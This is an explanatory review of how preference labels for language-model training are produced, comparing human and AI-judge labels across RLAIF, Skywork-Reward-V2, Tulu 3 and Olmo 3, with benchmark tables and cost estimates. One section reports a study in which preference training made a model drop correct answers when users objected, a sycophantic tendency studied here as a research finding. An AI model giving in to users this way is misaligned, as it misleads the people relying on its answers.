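In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested whether judge labels could replace human ones in RLHF, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They trained Google's PaLM 2 Extra-Small with the much larger PaLM 2 Large as judge. The human labels came from the Reddit summary and Anthropic dialogue datasets, and human evaluators scored the results.

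| Measure | Starting model | Judge labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, win rate against the starting model | – | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate against the starting model | – | 63% | 64% |
| Responses rated harmless | 64% | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Judge labels did equally well even though the reward model trained on them predicted people's choices between summaries less accurately (74.2% against 79.3%).

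Lee and colleagues also pooled human and AI labels for summarisation. The resulting model beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone. Adjusted for summary length, the figures were 61% and 67%. Evaluators showed no clear preference between the two models in a direct comparison, so pooling brought no measurable benefit. This is unsurprising, because the human dataset was already large and nothing corrected the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues suggested using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the new model's responses.

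### How Skywork-Reward-V2 uses human labels

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers at Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and used those to train reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. DPO could use the same labels, but the researchers didn't test that.

The first stage covered about a million pairs. Language models wrote a short description of each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it was, what the user probably wanted and a guideline for choosing. The researchers then ran eight rounds of the following loop:

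1. People label some of the pairs, which form the gold set. They may consult search engines and language models, but they make the final choice.
2. A reward model trains on the silver set, which contains the AI judges' labels. The researchers keep the version that best predicts the gold labels.
3. They look for gold pairs that this model gets wrong or is unsure about, and draw similar pairs from the unchecked pool. A wrong prediction brings in up to eight similar pairs. A correct one made with 60% confidence brings in up to four, and one made with 90% confidence brings in one.
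4. Several AI judges label the new pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each judge answers repeatedly, and the researchers combine the answers. The new labels join the silver set.

The second stage processed the other 39 million or so pairs without new human labels. None of their existing labels had originally come from people. The researchers sent a pair to the judges only if the reward model from the first stage disagreed with its label. The judges then decided the label, again with gold examples in view. A second reward model, trained only on gold labels, provided a further check. People who reviewed a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept and 92% of those the models had reversed.

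Human labels therefore mainly validate the reward model and guide the judges, while the silver set provides most of the training data in the first stage. But gold labels also train the second reward model, and some of the tests below use both sets together for training.

The human share is tiny, but its exact size is unclear. The paper gives an upper limit of 500,000 human-checked pairs, just under 2% of the final dataset. It also describes a team of fewer than 20 people who labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, or 0.3% to 0.5% of the dataset.

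### What the human labels contributed

The most useful test repeats the eight rounds without human labels or examples. The table gives average scores on benchmarks that check whether a reward model picks the better response. "Reversed" means the researchers also flipped the labels that the process had rejected and trained on those pairs.

| Training data | Seed data | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
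|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked pairs | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| No human labels | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| No human labels, reversed | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| With human labels | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| With human labels, reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

By the last round, human labels added 4.8 points when rejected labels were not flipped and 8.5 points when they were. Flipping added 4 points when people had guided the process but only 0.3 when they hadn't. Without human guidance, the judges and the reward model were apparently poor at identifying wrong labels.

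It is less clear that human judgement itself made the difference. In a test limited to the first round, the reward model started at 71.0. When people saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised it to 71.4. Adding the machine-written descriptions raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2. The three groups of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided people may be due to chance. People made the best labels with a lot of help from AI. A fairer control would give AI judges the same tools and instructions but no human examples.

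Agreement rates show the same pattern. On pairs with an objective answer, people without language-model tools matched the gold labels 81% of the time, while AI judges shown similar gold examples matched them 93% of the time. But people had used those tools to make the gold labels, so the comparison favours labellers that resemble the tools.

The gold set also underrepresents matters of taste. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences.

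The benchmarks may undervalue human labels too, because models or automatic checks produced most of their answers. The researchers trained one reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets. A judge-labelled dataset built for OLMo 2 had the highest average across seven benchmarks, 69.4, while a set of 100,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena averaged 61.7. On the one benchmark made of Chatbot Arena votes, though, the human votes came first with 69.4%, compared with 63.1% for the OLMo 2 data. Training on votes from the same website surely helped, but an average dominated by automatic labels would hide this advantage.

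The final reward models were useful for training language models. Reinforcement learning with the best 8B version the researchers tried raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score across four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, while an older 27B reward model raised it to 34.4. The researchers didn't repeat this with a reward model built without people, so they didn't measure how human labels affect the finished language model.

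### DPO pipelines without human labels

*Tulu 3* (2024) trained a family of open models on preference pairs made with an updated version of UltraFeedback's method. GPT-4o judged responses from a pool of models that included the one being trained.

A year later, *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reported that updating this recipe with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and newer models to write the responses gave no gain over the old OLMo 2 data. The developers suspected that all the responses had become good, which left too little contrast between winner and loser. They therefore always included responses from weak models and used the worst response as the loser. They also tried delta learning, in which a larger model's response always wins.

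| Preference data for a 7B model | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.9 |
| Old OLMo 2 data | 55.5 |
| New judge and response models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as loser | 57.4 |
| Delta learning only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judge labels | 60.4 |

The developers conclude that the last two sources complement each other. But more than two thirds of the 2.8-point gain over delta learning alone comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. On three of the other eight benchmarks, the combination scored slightly lower.

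The developers also dealt with length bias without human labels. In a fifth of the unfiltered judge-labelled pairs, the preferred response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. For the chat and multi-turn data, they kept only pairs whose responses differed by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered some scores after DPO, particularly in mathematics, but when the developers read the responses, they almost always preferred the shorter ones. At the 7B size, the filtered version also did better after later reinforcement learning.

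Human preferences influenced Olmo 3 through the choice of which model to release, rather than through preference labels. Its developers read responses from candidate models before making that choice, a check they call a "vibe test". The check can catch an obvious fault like wordiness, but it depends on the tastes of a few researchers.

### A bias that single pairs do not reveal

The Olmo 3 data is public, so outsiders could look for less obvious faults. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines the preference pairs used to train the 7B Instruct model. About 125,000 came from delta learning, GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and 10,000 were multi-turn conversations.

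They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and then objected to its answers in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone gave 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. The judge-labelled pairs alone caused less than half of the full increase.

Only 11 conversations in the data include a user correcting a fact, and none of their preferred responses abandons a correct answer. However, the large Qwen model that wrote the preferred responses gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one that wrote the rejected responses. The trained model somehow picked up this tendency from ordinary answers to unrelated prompts. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs made little difference.

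More human labels probably wouldn't have helped. A person comparing these responses would usually pick the larger model's answer too, because it is better. The human labels would agree with the existing ones, leaving a method such as DeDPO almost no error to correct. Changing which models write the responses looks more promising. Tulu 3's original data came from a varied pool of models, and its DPO stage slightly reduced this kind of sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophancy.

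### What the labels cost

Published prices are rough estimates. Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI judge's label. The human figure is Google Cloud's 2023 list price for reading about 300 words. The AI figure covers two GPT-4 calls, one for each order of the responses, although their own judge was PaLM 2. Neither figure includes the cost of training annotators.

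*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per human label and a labelling time of 10 seconds to five minutes per pair. For planning, it assumes $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per judge label with human examples and $0.01 per pair in the automatic stage. Its sample budget of $50,000 is too low, because 50,000 human labels and 500,000 judge labels would use all of it, leaving nothing for the several million automatic pairs it also includes.

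A human label costs about ten times as much as a judge label in both sets of figures, but this gives the judge a smaller advantage than it seems. The judge in the RLAIF study agreed with people on 78% of the summary pairs where the human labeller was confident. At that study's prices, the best mix is less than 1% better than spending the whole budget on human labels, according to the earlier formula for estimating a single average. The gain would be 28% if judge labels cost a hundredth as much as human ones. Model training may benefit more from judge labels than this calculation suggests, as it did in the image experiments.

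Time can limit labelling as much as money can. If 20 people worked throughout the Skywork project, each labelled only 100 to 150 pairs a week. In their study of careless annotators, Liu and colleagues assumed about 1,000 a week.

### From preference pairs to checkable rewards

Preference labels are now only one part of training. Olmo 3 follows DPO with reinforcement learning that uses no preference pairs. In that stage, 80% of the prompts for the Think model and 71% for Instruct have verifiable rewards, which a program calculates by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one, running tests on code, or checking that the response follows a precise instruction. The rest are general chat prompts, where a language model scores the response.

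Such scores can also follow a rubric, a written list of criteria for a good answer. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards as an extension of AI feedback to tasks whose answers a program can't check. A person may still write or approve the criteria, but nobody has to choose between two responses.

The stages improved different abilities in the 7B Instruct model. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the score was 65.1 after supervised fine-tuning, 79.6 after DPO and 87.3 after reinforcement learning. On the AI-judged AlpacaEval 2, the score rose from 21.8 to 43.3 with DPO, then fell to 40.9 after reinforcement learning. All of the improvement in chat, as measured by an AI judge, therefore still came from preference pairs.

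Olmo 3 notes that earlier work used preference training mainly to match human values, whereas its own preference training is meant to improve abilities such as reasoning. This makes human judgement less necessary for many pairs. Companies still pay for human comparisons when they evaluate models. In his lecture on preference data, Lambert notes that Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026, within eight months of starting to sell such tests.

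### What developers' reports leave out

Developers' reports describe recipes that worked, and these usually change several things at once. During the Skywork project, the researchers replaced weaker judges with newer ones, some of which could search the web. Better judges, as well as more human labels, may therefore have contributed to the rise in scores from round to round.

Results also transfer poorly between recipes. Pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B raised the average score of Olmo 3's 7B starting model by 5.7 points. When Curci and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B on pairs from the same two models, its average rose by only 0.3 points. The prompts, trained model and benchmarks all differed, so there is no way to tell which mattered.

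Commercial developers disclose much less. Lambert says that very few open models come with human preference data and an account of how it was collected, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples. Companies normally keep their instructions to labellers private. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, in 2022 but later removed them. Without the instructions and the labels, outsiders can't calculate what share of the labels came from humans or check whether a model behaves in the way its labellers were told to prefer.

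The open pipelines may therefore be a poor guide to what the largest companies do. A university or non-profit institute may leave out human labels because it can't afford a $500,000 contract, while a company with a larger budget may still buy many of them.
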